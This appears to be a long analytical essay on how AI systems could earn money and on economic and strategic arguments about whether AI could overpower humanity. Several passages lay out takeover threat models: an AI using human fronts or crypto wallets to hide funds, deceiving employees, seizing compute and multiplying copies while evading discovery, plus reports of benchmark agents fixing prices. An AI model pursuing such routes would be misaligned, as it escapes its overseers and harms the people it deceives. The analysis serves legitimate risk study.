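An AI that does paid work earns money for whoever runs it. Legal systems treat software as property, so an AI cannot own its earnings, sign a contract in its own name or open a bank account. It can still control money, for example when a company lets it spend from the company's account. The AI then chooses what to buy, although the company is legally the buyer.

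An AI acting without its owner's permission would need a way to hold money, even if it got the money by hacking. It might find a person willing to let it use their name. From 2020 to 2023, an American named Christina Chapman helped North Korean programmers pose as US residents and get remote jobs at more than 300 companies, according to the US Department of Justice (2025). She kept their work laptops at her home, and the scheme brought in over $17 million. The programmers were people, but their employers couldn't tell who was doing the work, so an AI with a similar helper might also go unnoticed.

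An AI could hold cryptocurrency without giving a name, because anyone who has the secret key to a wallet controls the money in it. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on X, and strangers then sent it tokens that were worth millions for a time. The chatbot's creator, Andy Ayrey, kept control of the wallet. An AI with its own key could pay some people and server companies directly, but most sellers want ordinary money, and the exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into it usually ask for identification.

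An AI also has to cover its running costs. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. A copy that writes 35 tokens a second without stopping would cost about $121 a day, or $5 an hour, plus a charge for input tokens.

### Selling remote work

The simplest lawful way to earn that much is to sell work that people already buy online. Two tests measure how well AI does such work.

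*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 mostly digital occupations, whose American workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. A task takes a professional seven hours on average. Other professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's without being told which is which, and the AI's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 whole projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

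| Test | Best score at launch, autumn 2025 | Later best scores |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 47.6% | 70.9% (December 2025), 86.0% (2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% | 15.8% (July 2026), 21.3% (October 2026), 41.3% (November 2026) |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 70.9%, as reported by Arora (2025) in *GDPVAL*. Grok 4.6 scored 86.0%, according to Mercor, a company that sells training data to AI developers. That score suggests that AI now does better than experienced professionals at most of these tasks, but Mercor also tested five models on its own extended version, where they scored only 58 to 65%. The ranking also changed, with Fable 5 scoring lowest of the five on the original tasks and highest on the extended set. Perhaps some developers had trained their models on work very similar to the public tasks, though Mercor's additions may also be harder.

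GDPval also leaves out much of what makes a job difficult. Each request contains all the necessary background, and nobody has to ask a client what they meant. Patwardhan and colleagues found that AI did worse when given less context. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) makes a similar criticism of both tests and concludes that even high scores would not show that AI could take over a whole digital profession.

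Scores on the Remote Labor Index started much lower because its projects are larger and need more kinds of software. In July the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* described a commission to redesign a bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture that was supposed to show its 3D model, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model was misshapen. An AI judge built to replace the human judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold, partly because spotting such a fake requires opening and inspecting the 3D file.

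AI models did not succeed less often on projects that took people longer, whereas METR found that they did on software tasks. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes when a person would need hours, yet they fail to transcribe a short piece of music. A time horizon is therefore a poor guide to how much freelance work an AI could sell.

By November Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, more than double the 17.9% of its predecessor, Fable 5.1. A customer might still have no reason to use it. Suppose that each attempt costs $100 in computing and another $50 for someone to check the result, and that the customer hires a freelancer whenever the AI fails. Trying the AI first saves money only if

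$$p \times H > A + C$$

where p is the AI's chance of success, H is the freelancer's fee, A is the cost of the attempt and C is the cost of checking.

| AI's success rate | Freelancer's fee above which trying AI first saves money |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | $6,000 |
| 15.8% | $949 |
| 41.3% | $363 |
| 90% | $167 |

With these costs, an AI that succeeds 41.3% of the time is worth trying on the index's average project, which costs $633, but not on its median one. A customer who knew in advance which projects suit AI would do much better. Early successes were mainly in audio, logos and advertisements, reports and data retrieval, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. An AI selling its own work would have to choose its projects carefully too, since clients would soon stop hiring a freelancer who failed on six jobs out of ten.

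Results from an ordinary workplace are similar. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the regular work of Epoch AI's staff, such as graphic design and planning research. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Earlier in the year, one of Epoch's researchers had tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task.

An AI that does good work may still earn little, because its competitors can use the same models. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 2.3 million contracts on the freelance site Upwork. After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to it. Freelancers' education, experience and ratings became less predictive of who got hired, while their hourly asking rate became more predictive.

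The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) reports that Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, but the average payment per contract fell by 13%. Pay for more complex work may fall less. In November, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint project with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours.

### Running a business

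An AI that runs a business earns the profit instead of a fee, but it has to make good decisions for months. In the original Vending-Bench, Backlund and Petersson (2025) of the testing company Andon Labs gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. It was also erratic. In one run it treated the machine's daily $2 fee as a cybercrime and tried to report it to the FBI.

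According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the harder version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led in November 2025 with about $5,500. In August 2026 Andon Labs made three models compete on the same simulated street, and Claude Opus 5 finished with the most money, $11,182 on average, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs had estimated that a good strategy without rivals could make about $63,000 in the year. The two settings are not quite comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that AI could still get much better at running a business.

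The competing models also tried to fix prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price by email and soon sold below it. Real shops that made such an agreement would probably be breaking competition law, and their owners would be responsible.

Anthropic and Andon Labs tried the same thing with real customers in *Project Vend* (2025). A Claude model ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, choosing the stock, setting prices and emailing suppliers, while people filled the shelves. The shop lost money. Staff talked the model into discounts, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also passed up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, saying it would keep the request in mind.

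A later phase used stronger models, better record-keeping and a second AI as chief executive. The shop mostly stopped selling at a loss, and the business expanded to New York and London. But the AI considered a contract to buy onions at a fixed future price, which is illegal in the United States, and offered someone a security job at less than the minimum wage. Such mistakes are serious even when the sums are small, because a bank or licensing authority can close a business that breaks the law.

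The 2025 models in Project Vend too readily did what customers asked, and customers took advantage of it. A business run by AI would face the same pressure from suppliers and customers, many of whom would be using persuasive AI themselves. No published experiment shows how well the models of late 2026 would run a real shop.

### Trading

Financial markets seem well suited to an AI trying to earn money, since a trader needs no customers and can work entirely by computer. But the trader needs an account with a broker, who will ask who owns the account. Trading also changes prices. Someone who buys a large number of a company's shares pushes the price up and so pays more for the later part of the order.

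In many markets, the extra cost grows roughly with the square root of the order's size, which gives

$$\text{profit} = Q \left( e - k\sqrt{Q/V} \right)$$

- Q is the amount the trader buys.
- e is the trader's edge, the percentage by which the share is underpriced.
- V is the value of all trading in the share that day.
- k sets how strongly orders move the price.

Suppose a share trades $100 million a day, an AI correctly works out that it is 1% too cheap, and k is 2%.

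| Amount bought | Average extra cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.20% | $8,000 |
| $4 million | 0.40% | $24,000 |
| $11.1 million | 0.67% | $37,000 |
| $16 million | 0.80% | $32,000 |
| $25 million | 1.00% | $0 |

The AI can make at most $37,000, however much money it has. To earn more, it must find other mispriced shares, and a better trader would find more of them. But rivals are looking for them too, and each rival that trades on a mispricing makes it smaller.

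The Medallion fund of the American firm Renaissance Technologies, perhaps the most successful trading operation in history, earned about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). It turned away outside investors and paid out its profits to stay near $10 billion, because it could not invest much more at such high returns. An AI with the same skill that started with $10,000 would need about 27 years to reach $10 billion. An AI could still get very rich by trading, especially if it started with a lot of money, but Medallion's record is evidence against the idea that it could quickly buy up the world's companies this way.

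### Inventing

An inventor can in principle earn far more than a freelancer, because one design can sell millions of times. AI has already produced new mathematics and algorithms, which suggests it could produce valuable inventions. The law is a bigger obstacle here. A US appeals court in 2022 and the UK Supreme Court in 2023 rejected patent applications from Stephen Thaler that named his AI system as the inventor. A person who contributed enough to the invention could apply instead, or the AI's operator could keep the method secret.

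Inventors also usually keep little of the value they create. William Nordhaus (2004) estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* that innovators captured about 2.2% of it and consumers got nearly all the rest. At that rate, an AI that invented something worth $1 billion to society would earn about $22 million. It would earn this quickly only if the invention were software, because a new drug needs years of trials and a new battery needs a factory.

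### Unlimited AI at 95% of tasks

The effect on the whole economy depends more on how much human work an AI can replace than on what it can own. Economists often model production as a list of tasks that people or machines can do. An important number in these models is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At an elasticity of zero, there is no substitution, just as extra wheels can't make up for a car's missing engine. At 0.5, if the price of one task doubles relative to another, customers buy only about 30% less of it relative to the other.

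With 100 equally important tasks and an elasticity of 0.5, total output is

$$Y = \frac{100}{1/y_1 + 1/y_2 + \dots + 1/y_{100}}$$

where Y is the economy's output and each y is the amount done of one task. Now suppose AI becomes unlimited at 95 of the tasks:

1. At the start, 100 workers each do one unit of a different task. The bottom of the fraction is 100, so output is 1.
2. AI does unlimited amounts of 95 tasks, so 1/y falls to zero for each of them. The other five tasks still have one worker each. Output is 100/5, or 20.
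3. The 95 displaced workers move to the other five tasks, which now have 20 workers each. The bottom of the fraction is 5 × 1/20, or 0.25, and output is 100/0.25, or 400.

Unlimited AI therefore raises output at most twentyfold if people stay at their tasks, and at most four hundredfold if everyone moves to the remaining 5% of tasks. These bottleneck tasks limit everything that depends on them. A translator can't quickly become an electrician, so output would probably stay well below the higher figure for years.

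The working definition requires only "almost all" tasks, so an AI could meet it by doing better than people at 95% of them. The share of tasks that still need people greatly affects the two limits. If people remained necessary for 20% of tasks instead of 5%, the limits would be five and 25. At 1%, they would be 100 and 10,000.

The supply of any real AI is limited, and wages depend on how large that supply is. In the next table, AI does a fixed amount of each of the 95 tasks, all 100 workers do the other five, and markets pay everyone what one more unit of their work is worth.

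| AI's output per task | Total output | Workers' share of income | Average wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 5% | 1 |
| 100 | 83 | 21% | 17 |
| 1,000 | 290 | 72% | 210 |
| Unlimited | 400 | 100% | 400 |

At first, output grows twentyfold but the average worker gains nothing, because the owners of AI receive 95% of all income. As AI becomes more plentiful, its work gets cheaper, and the tasks that only people can do become so valuable that workers end up with most of the income. This depends on people being able to do those tasks, and anyone who can't learn any of them gets none of the gain.

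### When AI can do the last tasks too

If AI learns to do the last five tasks as well, both the limit on output and the high wages disappear. When AI that does 1,000 units of each of its 95 tasks (95,000 units in all) can spread that effort over all 100 tasks, output rises from 290 to 951. But each worker now supplies just one of 95,100 interchangeable units of labour, so workers' share of income falls from 72% to about 0.1%, and the average wage falls from 210 back to 1. Further growth then depends on the supply of chips, energy and materials.

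By the standard economic principle of comparative advantage, people would still have some work, because even a very capable AI has limited computing power and its owners would use it where it is most valuable. But that work might not pay enough to live on. If $5 of computing replaces an hour of somebody's work, no employer will pay much more than $5 for that hour unless customers specifically want a person, as some will, at least for priests, footballers and perhaps nurses.

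The $5 cost would also keep falling. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing costs fall fourfold each year, as hardware improves about 1.5 times and the efficiency of running models triples. At that rate, $5 of computing would cost about 8 cents in three years, and a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten.

Prices have fallen even faster than costs. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of five to 13 each year since 2023. They call the likely result "Cognitive Industrialization", in which the mental work that AI can already do becomes a commodity that customers can buy from any of several suppliers. This would happen even if AI never became more capable. One of their examples of such work is translating Bun, a 500,000-line software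 project, from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

They also say the cost might fall more slowly because better models may need much more computing, and because users may need the best model whenever they face an opponent, as in defending a network. Cheaper AI makes the remaining human tasks more expensive by comparison, which gives companies more reason to automate them, but it does not remove the bottlenecks.

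### Forecasts of explosive growth

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, found forecasts of AI's effect on the economy ranging from a few percent of extra output over a decade to "explosive" growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising. They explain that the high forecasts assume AI will match people at everything and improve itself, while the low ones consider only models of about GPT-4's ability and allow for slow adoption.

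The best-known model of rapid growth is Epoch AI's GATE (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025). In this model, investment buys computing power, which lets AI do more tasks. This automation raises output, and people invest some of that output in more computing power. Growth can pass 20% a year while people still do many of the tasks. The formula above shows that this is possible, since unlimited AI at just 30% of tasks would roughly double output if the displaced workers moved to the other 70% (1/0.7² = 2.04). Growth would average about 20% a year if the change took four years, but 3.6% a year, which is strong but not explosive, if it took 20 years.

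In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) rank tasks by how much computing they require and ask what happens to wages as machines become able to do harder ones. If there is a hardest task and machines can eventually do it, wages rise for a time and then collapse, much as in the example above. If there are always harder tasks left for people, wages may keep rising forever. The dispute over wages is therefore partly about whether there is a limit to how hard human tasks can get.

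*We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that computing power keeps growing and that AI can eventually do all the work essential to growth. Output then grows in proportion to computing power. People may still do some less essential work, but their wages cannot exceed the value of the computing needed to replace them, and their share of income tends to zero. This doesn't necessarily make workers poorer than they are today, since in the example above their wage ends where it started while the economy becomes 951 times as large.

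### The case for slow change

The economist Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that an economy's strength, like a chain's, depends on its weakest links. Software makes up roughly 2% of the American economy, so on this view unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2% if nothing else changed (100/98 ≈ 1.02). Jones allows that AI could eventually transform the economy, but he expects the weak links to delay the change, perhaps by decades.

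His argument depends on the weak links staying weak. AI that writes unlimited software could also use it to design robots, plan deliveries and run laboratories, so "if nothing else changed" is a big assumption. The weak links that last longest would probably be tasks that require physical work or a legally responsible person.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that forecasters focus too much on what AI can do and too little on how fast organisations adopt it. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because replacing a steam engine with an electric motor achieved little until owners redesigned the whole building around many small motors. Hospitals may similarly have to change their records, staffing, training and insurance to benefit from AI.

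The comparison with electricity, which was adopted slowly, is less convincing for new companies. A new firm can design itself around AI and take customers from an old one that adapts slowly, and it doesn't have to wait for anyone to lay cables. But a new hospital would need the same licences as an old one, so slow adoption seems much more likely in medicine, government and law than in advertising or software.

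### What the figures for 2026 show

American output per hour worked was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (US Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). This is about the average since 1947, so it isn't explosive growth. At that rate, output per hour doubles every 33 years, while growth of 30% a year would double output in less than three.

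US output as a whole grew faster, at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter. Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) attributes an upward revision partly to business investment in AI. The International Energy Agency expects $4 trillion of investment related to data centres by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). Building a data centre adds to output straight away, as building an office block does, so this growth is weak evidence of how useful the AI inside will be.

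Employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total income earned in the economy. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which this share is below half. The table above shows that automation could have this effect, but the share had been falling for decades before AI could do much office work. Weaker trade unions, growing corporate power and high profits are other possible causes, so we can't tell from this figure alone how much AI has contributed.

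AI can be very capable while productivity figures remain ordinary, for several reasons. The simplest is that large savings on some tasks at some employers become small when averaged over all work. If AI saves 40% of the time on 15% of tasks at a third of employers, it saves 2% of all working time. Spread over three years, that is less than 0.7% a year, which is hard to distinguish from the usual ups and downs in productivity growth.

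Some of the benefit also never appears in economic statistics. Huxiu reports that Upwork has lost business mainly in contracts of $500 or less, for jobs such as document translation that clients can now do themselves with AI. A client who paid a translator $100 added $100 to measured output, but getting the same translation from a chatbot subscription adds almost nothing.

Benchmarks, by contrast, overstate how much human work AI can replace. Hong and colleagues point out that developers sometimes train models for particular tests, and that tests favour work that is easy to grade. Benchmark scores also leave out the cost of checking the AI's work, which employers have to pay, so an AI that succeeds two times in five may save them nothing.

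The official figures also lag behind the technology. The third quarter ended on 30 September, when the best models could complete about one project in five on the Remote Labor Index. Six weeks later, Fable 5.2 could complete two in five. If employers take even a year to reorganise their work around such a model, productivity figures will not show the effect before late 2027.

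## Whether the combined abilities would be enough to overpower humanity

Success at hacking, persuasion or paid work could help an AI with the other two. An AI that tricks an employee may gain access to a company's systems, which it can use to get money or computing power. It can then hire people with the money and use the computing power to run more copies of itself, which can look for more employees to deceive. No published case shows an AI completing this cycle, and experts disagree about how far it could go. According to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, there is no clear consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to people losing control.

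| Link | What it needs | Where it could break |
|---|---|---|
| A deceived employee gives access | Someone whose account opens something valuable | A second person must approve, or the account opens very little |
| Access gives money | Funds to move, or data that somebody will buy | Banks freeze payments and exchanges ask for identification |
| Access gives computing power | Large numbers of advanced chips | The owner notices the lost capacity and switches the machines off |
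| Money hires people | A front that can sign contracts, and work that seems harmless | Workers ask questions, leave or go to the police |
| Computing power runs more copies | The AI's own weights | The developer keeps the weights secure |
| More copies strengthen every other link | Jobs that many copies can do side by side | Slow steps hold up the work, or rivals run more copies |

An AI that started small would have to repeat this cycle several times. Suppose it has 100 copies, each round doubles the number, and each round carries a 10% chance that someone discovers it and shuts everything down. It would need ten rounds to reach 100,000 copies and would get there about 35% of the time. With a 30% risk per round, it would get there only 3% of the time. But if each round multiplied the copies by ten, it would need only three rounds and would succeed 34% of the time even at the higher risk.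 One very large theft would therefore be more dangerous than steady growth.

Even a large sum of money would buy relatively few AI workers. At list price, the $7.2 billion that Americans lost to cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025 would pay for about 163,000 copies of Fable 5.2 for a year. That is roughly 0.5% of Li and Bye's low estimate of how many agents the world's chips could run. An AI would have to control a large share of those chips to outnumber the world's other AI workers.

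### Three arguments that the abilities suffice

Bostrom's takeover scenario, which *Superintelligence 8* summarises, moves from self-improvement through covert preparation to open action. As an argument, it runs:

1. Researchers build an AI that becomes better than they are at improving it.
2. By improving itself, the AI gains all six strategic abilities, each far beyond those of the rest of civilisation combined.
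3. It has a goal that people would oppose, and it hides this until they can no longer stop it.
4. Therefore it can take control, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

Bostrom's scenario assumes far more than the working definition, which an AI could meet without being better than people at AI research. He also argues that even humanity's present intelligence would be enough to take over much of the reachable universe, given patience, perfect coordination and no opponents. An AI on Earth would have opponents, so his scenario depends heavily on the enormous lead that self-improvement is supposed to provide.

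Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that no such lead is necessary:

1. AI can do whatever a skilled person working remotely can do.
2. Whoever trains the AI has enough computing power to run hundreds of millions of copies.
3. The copies work together against humanity.
4. They obtain some property and servers that people cannot shut down.
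5. Therefore they can kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone.

To estimate the number of copies, Karnofsky assumed that training the first such AI would take 10^30 calculations and that running one copy would take 10^14 a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years, which is equivalent to running 317 million copies for one year each. That many copies would equal about 6% of the world's working-age population. His figure looks reasonable compared with Li and Bye's estimate, though many companies own the world's chips.

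Karnofsky's argument comes closest to the working definition. If the definition compares AI with trained professionals, a qualifying system could do almost everything a remote worker can, but one missing skill, such as learning an unfamiliar job over months, could hold up the whole campaign. If the definition compares AI with everybody, it is too weak to support the argument.

He assumes that the copies cooperate in order to explore what would happen if they did. Small differences between their goals could break up the alliance, but he replies that AIs from very similar training processes would probably resemble one another more than they resemble people. He also compares a takeover to a civil war, which has warning signs but can start very quickly when people think they can win. The comparison is imperfect because a civil war divides a population, whereas nearly everyone would have a reason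 to resist an AI takeover.

The most pessimistic argument comes from Yudkowsky and Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), who say that a contest with a superintelligence "wouldn't even be close":

1. Companies will use something like today's methods to build an AI that is smarter than humanity collectively.
2. Those methods will give it goals that its developers neither chose nor understand.
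3. An AI with such goals would see little use in keeping people around.
4. It would win any conflict with humanity.
5. Therefore everyone will die.

Kraus (2025) reviews the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and quotes two descriptions it gives of the AI in question. One is a system that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, which is only somewhat stricter than the working definition. The other is "smarter than humanity collectively". The fourth step of the book's argument depends on this much stronger description, because an AI slightly better than each person at almost everything would not obviously defeat 8.3 billion people.

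Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including "economic, scientific, and military ones". If the definition includes military capacity, it almost guarantees that the AI would win, and the dispute is then over whether anyone will build such a system. MIRI's evidence that AI will not stop near human level includes Go, in which AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. But Go has exact rules and a clear winner, which open-ended research lacks.

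The book illustrates its argument with a story about an AI named Sable, which starts a pandemic, improves itself and invents microscopic self-replicating factories. Kraus objects that people could have made Sable's task harder at every obstacle it overcomes, for example by tightening security at AI companies and biology laboratories. He also finds it implausible that a world with an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would have no meaningful AI regulation, and that Sable's developers would do no real safety testing.

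Events have partly supported him. When AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, a British government institute was already testing the hacking abilities of leading models. But the Australian government took about three months to learn of the breach of its Medicare portal, which is closer to the inattention in the story.

### Power, chips and factories

An AI needs electricity, cooling, repairs and new chips, and at present people provide all of them. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, uses a model of bargaining to work out when this dependence protects people from an AI that does not care about them. Both sides can be better off together than without each other only if

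$$\theta < 1 - \max(\bar{x}, x_h)$$

- θ (theta) is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help.
- x̄ is the share of all resources that people need to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure going.
- x_h is the share that people need to be as well off as they were before AI.

Suppose people need 10% of resources to keep everything running and 20% to be as well off as before. An AI that would keep 70% of its productivity without people gains by leaving them 25% of resources, because it can use the other 75% at full productivity. An AI that would keep 90% gains nothing from any deal that leaves people better off than before, because it would have less than 80% of resources to use.

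The formula does not include the AI's raw capability. A brilliant AI that cannot keep a power station running still needs people. Once it no longer needs them, people have leverage only if they can threaten it with large enough losses (in this example, more than 20% of what it could produce). As the AI becomes more capable, any fixed amount of damage is a smaller share of what it could produce.

Mohseni assumes that AI will become more independent as it becomes more capable. Full independence would require AI that can do all human work and robots that can run the entire supply chain for computer chips. People might remain necessary if new tasks for them kept appearing. Comparative advantage might also keep them in work, but the economics writer Noah Smith, whom Mohseni cites, concedes that if more energy means more computing, it could be profitable to starve people and build more AI.

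Being needed by an AI doesn't guarantee that people will be treated well either. Each side in a negotiation can count on only what it would get if the talks failed. If an AI can threaten to ruin people, they may accept terms that leave them worse off than they were before AI existed, even if the AI never uses force. And an AI whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms once it is stronger.

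### The difficulty of physical action

An AI that could design a weapon would still need materials, machines and tests to make it. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would learn far more than people do from existing data, replace many experiments with simulations, and use its first real experiments to build faster laboratories. They also expect it to design technology that works despite remaining uncertainty. Kraus accepts that this could speed up research enormously, but doubts that it would make self-replicating factories easy to invent, especially for an AI only moderately better than people.

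Karnofsky says AIs could get people to do the physical work, or operate robots and military equipment remotely. Hiring people is more realistic in 2026 because robots are still limited, but it makes the AI dependent on its employees, any of whom could go to the police.

Scott Alexander argues in his *Superintelligence FAQ* that giving an AI no way to act on the world, as a precaution, would make it useless. People would have no reason to build it if they never used its answers, but using them lets the AI affect the world. For example, if its guards ask for a cancer cure and manufacture whatever it describes, they have given it a way to affect millions of people. This is less of a problem when people can check an answer without trusting its source, as they can with a mathematical proof.

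### Rival AI systems on the human side

A hostile superintelligence would probably face other AIs as well as people. Kraus expects that billions of highly competent AI agents could exist by the time anyone builds a superintelligence, and many of them might help to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to steer those agents either, so the agents might cooperate with one another but not with people. Kraus thinks that alignment, meaning getting an AI to have the goals its developers intend, may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares believe, and may not need to be perfect to prevent such an alliance.

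Whether AIs could overpower humanity depends heavily on whether they would all turn against people together. Suppose ten models each do a tenth of the world's AI work, and each has a 10% chance of turning against people. If these chances are independent, a majority of the models will turn in only about one case in 7,000. If all ten have the same hidden flaw because their developers trained them in the same way, there is a 10% chance that they all turn. Variety among AI systems could therefore be worth more than a small improvement in any one of them.

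Competition could also restrain an AI that people are too weak to punish. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that misaligned goals and an enormous difference in strength are "not enough to guarantee catastrophe". It first considers a superintelligence that people can credibly threaten to punish, then one that is too powerful to punish but must compete with rivals for what people produce, and then one that also has no rivals. The worst case is a powerful AI with no long-term stake in humanity's future.

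### RAND's study of extinction

RAND, an American research organisation with a long history of work on nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Its researchers set out to disprove their own hypothesis that no one can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team studied three ways in which an AI might try to kill everyone:

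- **Nuclear war:** The team found no plausible way for this to cause extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, some people would probably survive.
- **Engineered disease:** The researchers could not rule this out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, while a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
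- **Extreme heating:** Enough of certain industrial gases, far more potent than carbon dioxide, could make the planet uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat, but was unsure how AI would be instrumental in it.

In every scenario, the AI would need to aim for human extinction, control key physical systems, persuade people to help it, and keep running without human maintenance. The last of these is the hardest today. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the RAND report as saying that if a disease killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". According to the report, an attacker could also combine methods, which would make extinction more likely.

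In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025) replied that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI that had taken control could take as long as it liked to cause extinction or do anything else.

This is a good reason not to be reassured about takeover by RAND's result, since the study did not examine takeover. It also partly answers the argument from physical dependence, because an AI that ruled people could keep the engineers at work. But we can learn little from the example about how an AI would gain control. The Netherlands surrendered to an army that had already invaded and could bomb more cities, and an AI would need an equally convincing threat.

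The Observatory also asks why a superintelligence should limit itself to three methods that people have thought of. It could well find others, but nobody can test claims about methods they can't describe. A reader in the discussion below the reply asked for a single concrete counterexample. Critics see the lack of one as a gap in the argument, but supporters don't expect people to be able to give one, so the disagreement will be hard to settle.

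### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the important question is how much power AI has, meaning its ability to change its environment, and that intelligence is a poor guide to power. People have gained power over thousands of years by using tools, and they can use AI as another. *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor as calling superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

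They also doubt that greater intelligence would help with most tasks as much as it helps with chess. Narayanan writes in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on their paper, that "most tasks aren't like chess". In his account, a computer can easily beat human chess players because they are limited by how much they can calculate, whereas writing has intrinsic limits and medical research is limited by what nobody yet knows.

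On the evidence so far, AI has improved very quickly at finding software flaws, as it did at chess. Running a business and winning lasting support look less like chess. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. AI's victory over champion debaters does not refute this, because people lose nothing by changing their minds about a public policy in an online conversation.

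Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to work together. Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept his government as legitimate, and physicists do not run the world. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire in the 18th and 19th centuries.

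Patel's example is evidence against a single scheming genius taking over, but it supports Karnofsky's argument about numbers. If societies are powerful because many capable people cooperate, millions of cooperating AI copies could be powerful too, and one reader of Patel's essay replied along similar lines. The copies would still lack legitimacy, at least until people got used to obeying them. Patel expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways, which would transfer power without a takeover.

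The two sides agree more than their rhetoric suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) with the *AI 2027* forecasters, who expect rapid and drastic change. Both groups accept that the world would not be normal if, within the next decade, someone built and deployed AI that could do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They disagree about whether that will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor think such an AI would have to learn from long experience in the real world, which would limit the pace of progress.

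AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* instead predicts that within two to ten years, AI will begin a cycle of self-improvement that makes most claims about what it cannot do irrelevant. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI improves itself in this way.

### Ability without inclination

The working definition leaves out goals, so an AI able to overpower humanity might never try. The usual argument that it would try is that power and resources help with almost any goal. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) discusses the objection that extreme power generally serves a goal no better than moderate power, and replies that extreme power would serve many open-ended goals better.

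Suppose an AI has one task and a 99% chance of completing it with the computers it already has. If a failed takeover would end in its shutdown, trying makes sense only if the takeover is more than 99% likely to succeed. If its goal is instead to produce as much of something as possible, and a takeover would let it produce 1,000 times as much, trying makes sense even if the chance of success is only slightly above 0.1%. So whether an AI attempts a takeover may depend more on the kind of goal it has than on how intelligent it is.

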